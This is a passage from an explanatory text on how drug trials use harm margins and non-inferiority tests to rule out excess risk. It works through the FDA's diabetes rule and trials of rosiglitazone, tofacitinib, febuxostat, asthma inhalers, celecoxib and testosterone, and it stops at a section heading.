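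## How can a trial show that a harm is small enough?

Readers of a confidence interval must decide for themselves how much harm is too much. Researchers can instead decide this before the trial by setting a harm margin, the largest increase in a harm that they would tolerate. The trial then has to show that any increase is smaller than the margin, which a trial with too few patients will usually fail to do.

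Researchers should set the margin before they see the data. In the albiglutide trial, the upper limit for serious gastrointestinal events was 1.41, which is below a margin of 1.5 but above a margin of 1.4. Someone who chose between those margins after seeing the data could decide whether the drug passed.

### Testing against a margin

Researchers might set the margin, M, at 1.3 for heart attacks, meaning they would tolerate any increase below 30%. They usually measure the increase with a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events over time in the two groups and is interpreted much like a relative risk.

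In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that the true hazard ratio is 1, whereas in a margin test they assume that it is at least M. They conclude that the harm is small enough only if the data contradict this second assumption, which happens when the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below M. That limit falls below the true hazard ratio in 2.5% of trials, so if M is 1.3, a drug that raises the risk by exactly 30% has a 2.5% chance of passing.

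In *Rethinking Statistical Approaches to Evaluating Drug Safety*, Liu calls the ordinary approach "proof of hazard" and the margin approach "proof of safety". The table shows the possible results for a hypothetical drug when M is 1.3.

| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Has the trial shown a harm? | Has it ruled out an increase of 30% or more? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 (0.87 to 1.20) | No | Yes |
| 1.50 (1.10 to 2.05) | Yes | No |
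| 1.15 (1.04 to 1.27) | Yes | Yes |
| 1.10 (0.75 to 1.61) | No | No |

P-values alone wouldn't separate the results of 1.02 and 1.10, just as they didn't separate the two albiglutide harms. Researchers would normally call the drug with the result of 1.15 "non-inferior", which many readers would take to mean "no worse", even though the trial has shown that the drug is worse by a tolerable amount.

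Failing a margin test doesn't prove harm. Liu applied a margin of 1.5 to the first 18 months of APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw rofecoxib. The interval for that period included 1 but reached 2.15, so Liu was right that nobody could declare the drug free of excess risk in those months. But Liu also writes that the method can prove that rofecoxib and rosiglitazone "are of excessive cardiovascular risk", which repeats the original fallacy in reverse by treating a failure to rule out excessive risk as proof of it. A trial proves that an increase in risk exceeds the margin only if the lower limit of the interval is above the margin.

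### How many events does a margin need?

When the two arms are the same size and the drug has no effect, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√d, where d is the total number of events. The upper limit lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For a 90% chance that this limit falls below M, M has to lie another 1.28 standard errors up. Setting ln M equal to the sum of the two distances and solving for d gives

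d = 4(z_α + z_β)² ÷ (ln M)²

with z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 1.28. The table applies this to several margins. It also converts events into patient-years, at one event per 100 patient-years, and gives the highest estimate that would still pass with that number of events.

| Margin M | Events needed | Patient-years | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 126,500 | 1.07 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 61,100 | 1.11 |
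| 1.5 | 256 | 25,600 | 1.17 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 12,200 | 1.26 |
| 2.0 | 88 | 8,800 | 1.32 |

For a margin of 1.3, the researchers could follow about 12,200 patients for five years. A harmless drug would then pass 90% of the time. A drug that raised the risk by 10% would pass about 54% of the time, and one that raised it by 20% would pass about 17% of the time.

Requiring a margin test reverses the incentive to keep trials small. With only 340 patients, the company testing the invented arthritis drug would have almost no chance of passing one for heart attacks. Even a fairly large trial can be too small. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability* describes the plan for a trial of the diabetes drug Cycloset in at least 3,000 patients, with a margin of 1.5. The researchers calculated at least 62% power for serious cardiovascular events, so a harmless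 drug could have had up to a 38% chance of failing the test.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test sets a lower limit on the hazard ratio as well as the upper limit set by a harm margin. For a margin of 1.3, the matching lower limit is 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true hazard ratio is 1.3 or more and one that it is 0.77 or less. They conclude that the treatments are equivalent only if they reject both hypotheses. With a cut-off of 0.025 for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 95% confidence interval lies between 0.77 and 1.3.

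Equivalence tests suit generic drugs because a copy can put either too much or too little of the drug into the blood, and both are problems. A test for harm usually doesn't need the lower limit. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.60 (0.45 to 0.80) for heart attacks would fail the equivalence test because it prevents heart attacks. An equivalence test also needs more events, about 755 instead of 611, because chance can push the confidence interval past either limit.

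Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, describes a way to combine the two kinds of test. Researchers test for a difference first, and test for equivalence only if they don't find one. If they find neither, they call the trial inconclusive. This is much better than reporting "no significant difference", but it doesn't suit harms perfectly. If researchers find a small but significant harm, they don't test for equivalence, so they wouldn't record that they had also ruled out a large harm.

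### Rosiglitazone and the 2008 rule

Harm margins became routine for diabetes drugs after a dispute about rosiglitazone (Avandia), which the FDA approved in 1999. In several early trials, patients taking the drug had more cardiovascular events. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that European regulators asked in 2000 for a long-term trial, later named RECORD.

While RECORD was still running, the cardiologist Steven Nissen found a website where GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of rosiglitazone, had posted its trial results. In *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development*, he recalls that the company had agreed to post them when it settled a lawsuit over an antidepressant. He and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and reported in 2007 that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (95% interval 3% to 98%, p = 0.03).

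Critics objected that many of the trials were short and not designed to study the heart, and that there were few events. *Rosiglitazone*, a reanalysis of the data, found that with so few events the result could change with the statistical method. Still, pooled analyses by the manufacturer, the FDA and Cochrane supported the finding. In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market.

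The FDA then set new requirements for drugs in its guidance that December, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies had to compare major cardiovascular events, including cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, between the new drug and a control. Before applying for approval, they had to show that the upper limit of the 95% interval was below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial to show that it was below 1.3. If the limit was below 1.3, another trial might not be necessary.

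The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even with an upper limit under 1.8. The lower limit would then be at least 1.25, so the company would have ruled out an 80% increase in risk but also shown that the drug causes harm.

At 90% power, these limits require 122 and 611 events, and companies planned trials around those numbers. Medicine Matters reports that PIONEER 6, a trial of a semaglutide pill, stopped as soon as it had 122 events. According to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, the TECOS researchers planned to enroll about 14,000 patients in their trial of sitagliptin to collect 611 events.

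The 1.8 limit was a weak screen on its own. With 122 events, a drug that raised the risk by 30% would pass it about 44% of the time. The second limit was meant to exclude such a drug, but it applied only after patients had begun taking it.

### How much harm is tolerable?

The FDA didn't explain in the guidance why it chose 1.8 and 1.3, and no calculation could have produced them, because a margin is a judgement about how much harm a drug's benefits can justify. Liu would base it on how serious the harm is, who the patients are, how long treatment lasts and how large the benefit is. Liu would have clinicians, epidemiologists, pharmacists and statisticians set the margin together, but doesn't include patients, who bear the harm.

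A margin expressed as a ratio also doesn't show how many people a drug could injure while staying within it. If a million people with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 take a drug that just reaches a hazard ratio of 1.3, it causes about 3,000 extra events a year. If their risk is 3 in 100, it causes about 9,000. Levin and Soukup (2024), in *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment*, a training talk by two FDA statisticians, give the example of a drug that halves the risk of hip fracture and doubles the risk of heart attack. In one group of 1,000 patients, it prevents 20 fractures a year and causes one heart attack. In another group, with different starting risks but the same ratios, it prevents 10 fractures and causes 15 heart attacks, so only the first group would want the drug.

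Researchers could instead set the margin as an absolute difference, but Quartagno, Morris and colleagues (2023) point out in *A comparison of different population-level summary measures for randomised trials* that different measures imply different null hypotheses. If the margin is 3 extra events per 1,000 patient-years, for example, it equals a hazard ratio of 1.3 when the control group has 10 events per 1,000, but 1.6 when the control group has only 5, which is a much looser limit on the ratio scale. This is a realistic worry, because events in the salmeterol trial SMART occurred at about half the expected rate.

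The standard labels are lopsided too. *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims* uses the example of PRECISION, which compared the painkiller celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen, using a margin of 1.33. Celecoxib would count as "non-inferior" to naproxen if its true hazard ratio were 1.14, but as "superior" if the ratio were 0.88, an equally large difference in the other direction.

Stating a margin is still better than relying on "no significant difference". Someone who accepts that phrase as reassurance also tolerates some amount of harm, and the fewer patients the company enrolled, the larger that amount is. When the margin is stated, other people can at least object to it.

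### A careless trial can pass

Sloppy work tends to make the groups in a trial look more alike, which helps a drug pass a margin trial but usually hurts the company in a trial designed to show a benefit.

Suppose a drug raises the risk of heart attack by 50% while patients take it. In a trial with 611 events and a margin of 1.3, the drug has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. If patients spend 40% of the trial off the drug, and their risk returns to normal when they stop, the average hazard ratio falls to about 1.3 and the chance of passing rises to 2.5%. Suppose also that a third of the heart attacks recorded in the control group are really something else, and that the drug group has just as many false ones. The ratio then falls to about 1.2, and the chance of passing rises to about 17%.

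Missing the same share of events in both groups only makes the margin harder to meet, but missing a larger share in the drug group would bias the result in the drug's favour.

Combining several kinds of event into one outcome can also make a harm look smaller. If the drug raises only the risk of heart attack, by 50%, and heart attacks make up a third of events in the control group, the ratio for the combined outcome is about 1.17. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* found that the diabetes trials were well powered for their combined outcome but not always for the individual events in it.

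RECORD raised several of these concerns. It compared rosiglitazone with older diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients, and both doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking. The main outcome was any cardiovascular death or hospital admission, with a margin of 1.20. The final hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), so rosiglitazone passed because the upper limit was below the margin. For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), a result that *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* calls inconclusive. That interval includes both no increase and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported.

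In *Setting the RECORD Straight*, Nissen (2010) wrote that the company had acknowledged that 40% of patients were no longer taking rosiglitazone by the end of the trial. This would push the hazard ratio towards 1. Only about 0.5% of patients a year had a recorded heart attack, less than a third of the rate in a similar trial of pioglitazone. Nissen took this to mean that the researchers had missed most of the heart attacks.

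The FDA restricted rosiglitazone in 2010 and required GlaxoSmithKline to pay for an independent review of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University searched the trial's records for possible events and reassessed them. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports 68 patients with heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 60 in the control group, compared with 64 and 56 originally. The hazard ratio hardly changed, at 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59). It was 1.17 (0.81 to 1.70) when the researchers left out events more than 30 days after patients stopped treatment, so time off the drug doesn't seem to have hidden a large effect.

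Nissen wasn't persuaded, and told NEJM (2013) that the Duke team could judge only the files GlaxoSmithKline gave them. The FDA still eased the restrictions that year and later removed the last of them (FDA, 2015). The review makes gross misreporting less likely, but it couldn't make RECORD's estimates more precise, and the trial's data remain compatible with an increase of more than 50% in heart attacks.

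Defenders of margin trials can answer that researchers know how to prevent much of this. In the 2008 guidance, the FDA asked that independent committees judge events without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Levin and Soukup recommend following every patient to the end of the trial, including those who stop treatment.

Counting only events during treatment can also mislead, because the patients who stop may differ between the groups. Levin and Soukup illustrate this with roxadustat, an anaemia drug tested in three trials. A crude count of deaths during treatment gave 207 on roxadustat and 232 on the comparison drugs. An analysis that included deaths after treatment stopped and allowed for differences between the trials found 413 deaths on roxadustat and 369 on the comparison drugs, a significant increase in risk (hazard ratio 1.17, 1.02 to 1.35).

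Since each method can hide a harm, it makes sense to require a drug to pass both. PRECISION required celecoxib to meet the margin and to have an estimated hazard ratio no higher than 1.12, both among all patients as assigned and among those on treatment.

### Cost, delay and the 2020 draft

Collecting 611 events takes a lot of time and money, and patients who could benefit from a drug may have to wait for it. The FDA's answer in 2008 was that development wouldn't necessarily take longer if companies planned their trials well, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients*. Enrolling sicker patients helps because they have more events. At three events per 100 patient-years, a trial needs about 20,400 patient-years instead of 61,100, and it studies people who are likely to take the drug anyway. The two-step rule also let companies sell a drug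 while they collected most of the events.

A decade later, none of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by blocked blood vessels, so critics could reasonably ask whether the rule had been worthwhile. But some of the drugs turned out to lower cardiovascular risk, and RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular deaths as a result. Companies could test for harm and benefit in the same trial. *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial* sets out a plan to test empagliflozin against the 1.3 margin first and, if it passed, to test whether it was better than placebo. The rule may also have led companies to abandon riskier drugs early, though the completed trials can't show whether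 it did.

In 2018, FDA advisers suggested that longer and broader trials before approval could replace separate heart trials, as Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs* reported. The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. In the replacement draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the agency asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. The patients should include at least 600 with cardiovascular disease, 500 with chronic kidney disease and 600 over 65. Companies need to collect enough events to exclude a stated degree of risk only when a drug raises a particular concern.

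This gives a broader picture of a drug's harms but a much less precise estimate of its effect on the heart. At one event per 100 patient-years, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 on a control would produce about 80 events. That is enough to reliably rule out a doubling of the risk, but far too few to rule out a 30% increase. Sicker patients would have more events, but still not enough to rule out the smaller increase.

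The FDA's website still marks the 2020 document as a draft, "not for implementation", so new diabetes drugs in the United States no longer face a standard margin. Companies still use margins, though. *Interpreting Survodutide's CV Safety Data From SYNCHRONIZE-CVOT* (Bozkurt, 2026) describes a trial of an obesity drug that used one. *Orforglipron Shows CV Safety vs Insulin Glargine in ACHIEVE-4* (Halpern, 2026) reports another, of a diabetes pill, with a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.59 to 1.20). An interval that wide corresponds to about 122 events, the number needed for the old limit of 1.8, but the result would also have met the limit of 1.3.

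## What have trials designed to rule out a harm found?

Besides diabetes drugs, the FDA has required companies to test an arthritis pill, a gout drug, asthma inhalers, a painkiller and testosterone against a harm margin, usually because earlier trials had suggested a harm but were inconclusive. The arthritis pill did not meet its margin. The others did, but in two of those trials a different harm was more common on the drug.

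### Tofacitinib: not significant, but not cleared

Tofacitinib (Xeljanz) treats rheumatoid arthritis by suppressing the immune system. The FDA approved it in 2012 and required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to study the drug's effects on heart disease, cancer and infections. The resulting trial, ORAL Surveillance, enrolled 4,362 patients aged 50 or over with at least one risk factor for heart disease. A third took 5 mg of tofacitinib twice a day, a third took 10 mg twice a day, and a third had injections of a TNF blocker, an older type of arthritis drug. The median follow-up was four years.

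The two main outcomes were major cardiovascular events (heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death) and cancer, excluding common skin cancers. Pfizer had agreed with regulators in advance on a hazard ratio of 1.8 as the margin for each, according to *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events*, a review of tofacitinib and related drugs.

Cardiovascular events occurred in 98 of 2,911 patients on tofacitinib (3.4%) and 37 of 1,451 on a TNF blocker (2.5%). The FDA (2021) gives a hazard ratio of 1.33 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.94). The interval includes 1, and the p-value is about 0.14, so the researchers could truthfully have reported no significant increase in cardiovascular events. But the interval also includes 1.8, the trial's non-inferiority margin, so tofacitinib failed the non-inferiority test. Another review, *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus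 Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors*, warns against taking either finding as a sign that the two treatments are equivalent.

With this many events, a harmless drug would have failed the test about 14% of the time, and a drug that raised the risk by a third would have failed about 65% of the time. The failure is some evidence of harm, though well short of proof. The evidence was stronger for cancer, where the hazard ratio of 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) was statistically significant and also failed the margin.

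In September 2021 the FDA concluded that tofacitinib increases the risk of serious heart-related events, cancer, blood clots and death. It added these risks to the drug's boxed warning and limited its use to patients for whom a TNF blocker had failed or caused intolerable side effects. It did the same for two related drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib, neither of which had been through a comparable trial. The FDA's wording on heart-related events was a little too strong, because the confidence interval for those events doesn't establish an increased risk on its own. But the agency also knew that the risk appeared to rise with the dose and that more patients on tofacitinib had died or developed clots, so restricting the drug was reasonable when patients had an alternative.

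The trial had no placebo group. The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) notes that the difference could mean that tofacitinib harms the heart or that TNF blockers protect it. Merck had similarly argued that naproxen protected the heart, rather than that rofecoxib harmed it. The distinction matters less to a patient choosing between tofacitinib and a TNF blocker, who is worse off on tofacitinib either way.

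The result also depended on which events the researchers counted. In *Risk of extended major adverse cardiovascular event endpoints with tofacitinib*, Buch, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial with a wider outcome that included angina, blocked leg arteries, minor strokes and procedures to reopen heart arteries. This raised the number of patients with an event from 135 to 197 and lowered the hazard ratio to 1.07 (0.79 to 1.44), which would have met the margin easily. Heart attacks were more common on tofacitinib, but procedures to reopen heart arteries weren't, with a hazard ratio of 0.94, so adding them diluted the difference. Several of the authors worked for Pfizer. They disclosed that they had chosen the wider outcomes after the trial, and stated that the margin didn't apply to those outcomes. If Pfizer had been free to choose the outcome after the trial, it could have reported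 that tofacitinib met the margin.

An observational study called STAR-RA produced an estimate close to the trial's original one. Among patients selected to resemble those in ORAL Surveillance, the hazard ratio was 1.24 (0.90 to 1.69). *From concept to practice*, a review of these drugs in everyday use, suggests that the two studies may have reached different conclusions partly because STAR-RA had no preset margin. STAR-RA would have narrowly met a margin of 1.8, which ORAL Surveillance narrowly missed, although their results were nearly the same.

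### Febuxostat: a passed margin and more deaths

Febuxostat (Uloric) lowers uric acid, which causes gout. In trials before its 2009 approval, patients taking it had slightly more cardiovascular events than patients taking allopurinol, the standard drug. The FDA required the manufacturer, Takeda, to run a larger trial, CARES, in 6,190 patients who had both gout and cardiovascular disease. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and urgent treatment for unstable angina, and the margin was 1.3.

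Febuxostat met the trial's safety criterion. The main outcome occurred in 335 patients on febuxostat (10.8%) and 321 on allopurinol (10.4%), a hazard ratio of 1.03 with an upper confidence limit of 1.23. Results for the separate parts of the outcome were less reassuring.

| CARES | Febuxostat | Allopurinol | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 134 | 100 | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.73) |
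| Non-fatal heart attack | 111 | 118 | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.21) |
| Non-fatal stroke | 71 | 70 | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.41) |
| Urgent treatment for unstable angina | 49 | 56 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.26) |
| Death from any cause | 243 | 199 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.47) |

Patients on febuxostat had 34 more cardiovascular deaths, but the three non-fatal outcomes were slightly less common among them and made up about two-thirds of the events in the combined outcome. The combined outcome counted a death and an urgent procedure for angina equally, so it hid most of the difference in deaths.

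The researchers could have stopped the trial before this was clear. In April 2016, with about three-quarters of the planned events recorded, the upper limit was already 1.23, low enough to declare success under the trial's rules. The independent safety board advised them to continue because the figures for deaths differed between the analysis of all patients and the analysis of patients still on treatment.

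The FDA (2019) calculated 15 cardiovascular deaths for every 1,000 patients treated with febuxostat for a year, compared with 11 for allopurinol. It added a boxed warning and told doctors to reserve febuxostat for patients who couldn't take allopurinol or didn't respond to it.

It is far from certain that febuxostat caused those deaths. Cardiovascular death was one of several secondary outcomes, its p-value was 0.03, and the researchers didn't adjust for testing so many. A drug that kills through heart disease would probably also cause more non-fatal heart attacks, unless it killed by disturbing the heart's rhythm. The evidence for that is mixed. Sudden cardiac deaths made up most of the difference (83 on febuxostat and 56 on allopurinol), but hospital admissions for abnormal heart rhythms were similar in the two groups. The data were also poor, because more than half of the patients stopped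 taking their assigned drug and 45% didn't complete the trial's visits. A search company later found 199 deaths on top of the 442 the researchers had recorded.

European regulators had asked for their own trial, FAST, with the same margin of 1.3. Mackenzie, Ford and colleagues explain in *Long term cardiovascular safety of febuxostat in comparison with allopurinol* that they based this margin on precedent, including the diabetes trials, so the FDA's unexplained number had become a convention for other kinds of drug.

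FAST enrolled 6,128 patients, and only about 6% withdrew from follow-up. During treatment, the main outcome occurred in 172 patients on febuxostat and 241 on allopurinol, a hazard ratio of 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03). Twice as many patients stopped taking febuxostat as stopped allopurinol, which could distort a comparison limited to time on treatment. However, the hazard ratio for all patients as assigned was similar, at 0.89 (0.75 to 1.06). This time fewer patients died on febuxostat than on allopurinol (222 and 263), and the numbers of cardiovascular deaths were almost equal (117 and 122).

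Chance could explain much of the disagreement between FAST and CARES, so FAST does not refute CARES. The relative risk of cardiovascular death in FAST, calculated from the counts, is 0.96 (0.75 to 1.23), and a direct comparison with the CARES result gives a p-value of about 0.07. Combining the two results gives an estimate of about 1.13 (0.94 to 1.35), which is still compatible with a one-third increase in risk.

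The patients also differed. According to the UK regulator's notice, *Febuxostat* (2023), everyone in CARES had cardiovascular disease, compared with a third of the patients in FAST. About a third of CARES patients were starting treatment to lower uric acid, whereas everyone in FAST had already been taking allopurinol, for a median of six years. In 2019 the regulator had told doctors to avoid febuxostat in patients with major cardiovascular disease unless nothing else was suitable. After FAST, it softened this advice to say that the drug should be "used cautiously" in these patients.

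### Asthma inhalers: a warning removed

After the salmeterol trials, nobody knew whether long-acting beta-agonists were still dangerous when patients took them with an inhaled steroid, so the FDA required the manufacturers to run trials. Three enrolled more than 11,000 adults and adolescents each, and a fourth enrolled 6,208 children. For 26 weeks, patients took either both drugs in a single inhaler or the steroid alone.

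The main outcome was a serious asthma event: death, hospital admission or use of a breathing tube. The margin was 2.0 in the adult trials and 2.7 in the children's trial, and all four trials met their margin. The FDA (2017) pooled the three adult trials and found serious events in 116 of 17,537 patients on the combination and 105 of 17,552 on the steroid alone, a hazard ratio of 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44). In the children's trial, the hazard ratio was 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27), so a doubling of the risk was still possible.

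In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning about asthma deaths from the combination inhalers but kept it on inhalers that contained only a beta-agonist.

The FDA used the phrase "no significant increase in risk" in the headline of its notice. Similar wording had proved misleading for salmeterol in 1993. This time the trials had ruled out an increase of a specified size, and the FDA explained further down that they "were not designed to show that there is no increase in risk". A press release from the university of William Busse, who led the independent committee overseeing the trials, was less careful. It was titled *Combination therapy for asthma in adults is safe, study confirms*, and in it Busse said that the combinations "do not pose a higher risk".

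The original concern was about deaths, but almost all the serious events were hospital admissions. Busse's committee had planned to focus on deaths and breathing tubes, but only 4 of the 36,010 patients in its analysis, which included a trial that stopped early, died of asthma or needed a breathing tube. Both asthma deaths were in the combination group, and two deaths against none can't rule out an increase as large as the fourfold one in SMART.

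The absolute numbers are much more useful. Two of about 18,000 patients on the combination died of asthma, which puts the upper limit for the risk over six months at about 4 in 10,000. In SMART, about 10 in 10,000 patients on salmeterol died of asthma in a similar period. Patients in the later trials were therefore at much lower risk. These trials excluded people with a history of life-threatening asthma, so the result may not apply to them.

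The combination also had a benefit to weigh against any remaining risk. In the committee's analysis, 9.8% of patients on the combination had an asthma attack that needed steroid tablets or similar drugs, compared with 11.7% on the steroid alone, or about 18 fewer attacks per 1,000 patients. At the upper limit of the FDA's pooled interval, the combination would cause fewer than 3 extra serious events per 1,000. Some patients would still prefer to avoid the added risk of a serious event, but removing the warning looks right for most people with asthma.

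### Celecoxib: safe at what dose?

When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, celecoxib (Celebrex) came under suspicion because it belongs to the same class. In an earlier trial of whether celecoxib prevents bowel growths, patients taking 400 or 800 mg a day had more cardiovascular events than those on placebo. The FDA let Pfizer keep selling celecoxib but required a large trial of its effects on the heart.

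That trial, PRECISION, compared celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen in 24,081 patients with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease. A heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 2.3% of patients on celecoxib, 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The hazard ratio for celecoxib was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) against naproxen and 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) against ibuprofen. Celecoxib met the margin of 1.33, since both confidence intervals ended well below it.

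But the patients took an average of only 209 mg of celecoxib a day, about half the lower dose in the trial that had raised concern. Most had osteoarthritis, and the rules capped their celecoxib at 200 mg a day but let doctors raise the doses of the other two drugs. Critics objected that this compared a low dose of celecoxib with fairly high doses of the other drugs. This trial supports using celecoxib at about 200 mg a day, which many patients take, but it doesn't establish the risk at 400 mg.

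About 69% of patients also stopped taking their assigned drug, and 27% left follow-up. On average, patients took the drug for 20 of the 34 months of follow-up, so a harm could have looked much smaller than it was. But celecoxib also met the trial's safety criterion among patients on treatment, with a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.71 to 1.15) against naproxen. This makes it unlikely that stopping hid a large difference, though 20 months of treatment gives little information about the effects of ten years.

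Like ORAL Surveillance, PRECISION had no placebo group. It compared celecoxib with naproxen and ibuprofen, which carry the same boxed warning about heart attacks and strokes. The trial therefore showed that celecoxib was about as risky as those drugs, or less so, but could not show that it was harmless. The FDA later added the results to celecoxib's label and kept the boxed warning.

### Testosterone: harms outside the margin

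Testosterone differed because a small trial had already suggested harm. Researchers stopped the trial of 209 frail older men early after 23 men on testosterone and 5 on placebo had cardiovascular problems. Other studies contradicted this finding. In 2015 the FDA required manufacturers to warn on labels of a possible increase in heart attacks and strokes, and asked them to run a trial large enough to test for it.

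TRAVERSE enrolled 5,246 men aged 45 to 80 with low testosterone, symptoms of it, and either heart disease or a high risk of it. They used testosterone gel or a placebo gel. The margin was a hazard ratio of 1.5. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occurred in 7.0% of the testosterone group and 7.3% of the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.78 to 1.17). As in PRECISION, most patients (about 61%) stopped treatment early, which would have made a harm harder to detect. But if testosterone increased the risk by 50%, early stopping would have had to hide much of that increase to produce an upper limit as low as 1.17.

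The researchers also found higher rates of some harms that the margin didn't cover. Atrial fibrillation occurred in 3.5% of men on testosterone and 2.4% on placebo, and sudden kidney injury in 2.3% and 1.5%. Testosterone increases bone density, so the researchers hoped for fewer fractures, but in the part of the trial that studied bones, 3.5% of men on testosterone broke a bone compared with 2.5% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.43, 1.04 to 1.97). Any of these differences could be due to chance, because the researchers looked at many outcomes. If they are real, the drug caused about 10 extra fractures and 11 extra cases of atrial fibrillation per 1,000 men in about three years.

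In February 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to add the TRAVERSE results to testosterone labels and to remove boxed-warning language about an increased risk of cardiovascular events. It also required a warning about raised blood pressure, based on separate studies. Meeting a safety margin for heart attacks doesn't show that a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms, and the FDA kept the statement that testosterone isn't approved for men whose levels have fallen only because of age.

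### Comparing the trials

The table gives each trial's result for its main cardiovascular or asthma outcome. The fifth column shows roughly the largest number of extra events compatible with the data, which is the control group's risk multiplied by the increase at the upper limit of the interval.

| Drug and trial | Patients | Margin | Hazard ratio (interval) | Most extra events per 1,000 patients | What the regulator did |
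|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tofacitinib, ORAL Surveillance | 4,362 | 1.8, failed | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) | 24 in 4 years | Strengthened boxed warning, restricted use |
| Febuxostat, CARES | 6,190 | 1.3, passed | 1.03 (0.87 to 1.23) | 24 in 2.7 years | Added boxed warning about deaths, restricted use |
| Febuxostat, FAST | 6,128 | 1.3, passed | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03) | 2 in 3.6 years | Softened UK advice |
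| Beta-agonist with steroid, three adult trials | 35,089 | 2.0, passed | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) | 3 in 6 months | Removed boxed warning |
| Celecoxib against naproxen, PRECISION | 24,081 | 1.33, passed | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) | 3 in 2.8 years | Added results to label, kept boxed warning |
| Testosterone, TRAVERSE | 5,246 | 1.5, passed | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.17) | 12 in 2.8 years | Removed heart risk from boxed warning |

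A trial's margin and hazard ratio do not show how many extra events its result leaves possible, because that number also depends on how common the events are. Tofacitinib failed and febuxostat passed in CARES, yet neither trial could rule out about 24 extra events per 1,000 patients, over a period two-thirds as long in CARES. All the patients in CARES had cardiovascular disease, and they had events so often that even a 23% increase would have affected many of them. The asthma trials had a higher upper limit than TRAVERSE, 1.44 against 1.17, but serious asthma events were so rare that this limit corresponds to only a quarter as many extra cases, though over a much shorter period.

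Regulators evidently didn't rely on the margin alone either. The FDA loosened its warnings for two drugs that passed and tightened them for a third. In each case it considered deaths and other outcomes as well as the one the margin covered.

Some recent margins are much stricter than any in the table. A trial reported in 2025 compared tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, with dulaglutide in 13,299 patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Dulaglutide is an older drug that lowers the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so the researchers wanted to show that patients wouldn't lose that protection by switching, and they set the margin at 1.05.

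If tirzepatide and dulaglutide had been equally good, the trial would have needed about 17,600 events for a 90% chance of passing. It had about 1,660, so tirzepatide could pass only if it did better than dulaglutide in the trial, with a hazard ratio of about 0.95 or less. The result was 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01). The difference between the drugs was not significant by the usual test, but the researchers had ruled out all but a very small increase in risk.

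## When does finding no harm count as evidence of safety?

Most trials have no harm margin for the drug to meet, but their null results can still be evidence of safety, and sometimes strong evidence. Altman and Bland's title, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", is a fair warning about small trials but wrong as a general rule.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses bear tracks to show when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Someone who looks for tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none has evidence that no bear has visited recently, because a bear would probably have left some. The person has no such evidence if they never looked, or if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. In either case, they would be just as likely to see no tracks whether or not a bear had visited. Stephens applies the same reasoning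 to drugs. If nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of reports isn't even slight evidence that it has none.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, discuss the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. They think its strength depends on how likely the tests were to reveal a side effect, how often such tests give false alarms, and how plausible a side effect was beforehand. In one of their examples, a train timetable doesn't mention Hatfield, so the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. For a similar reason, finding no chest pain in a trial is better evidence of safety if investigators asked every patient about it at every visit than if they recorded it only when patients happened to mention it.

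### Measuring the evidence

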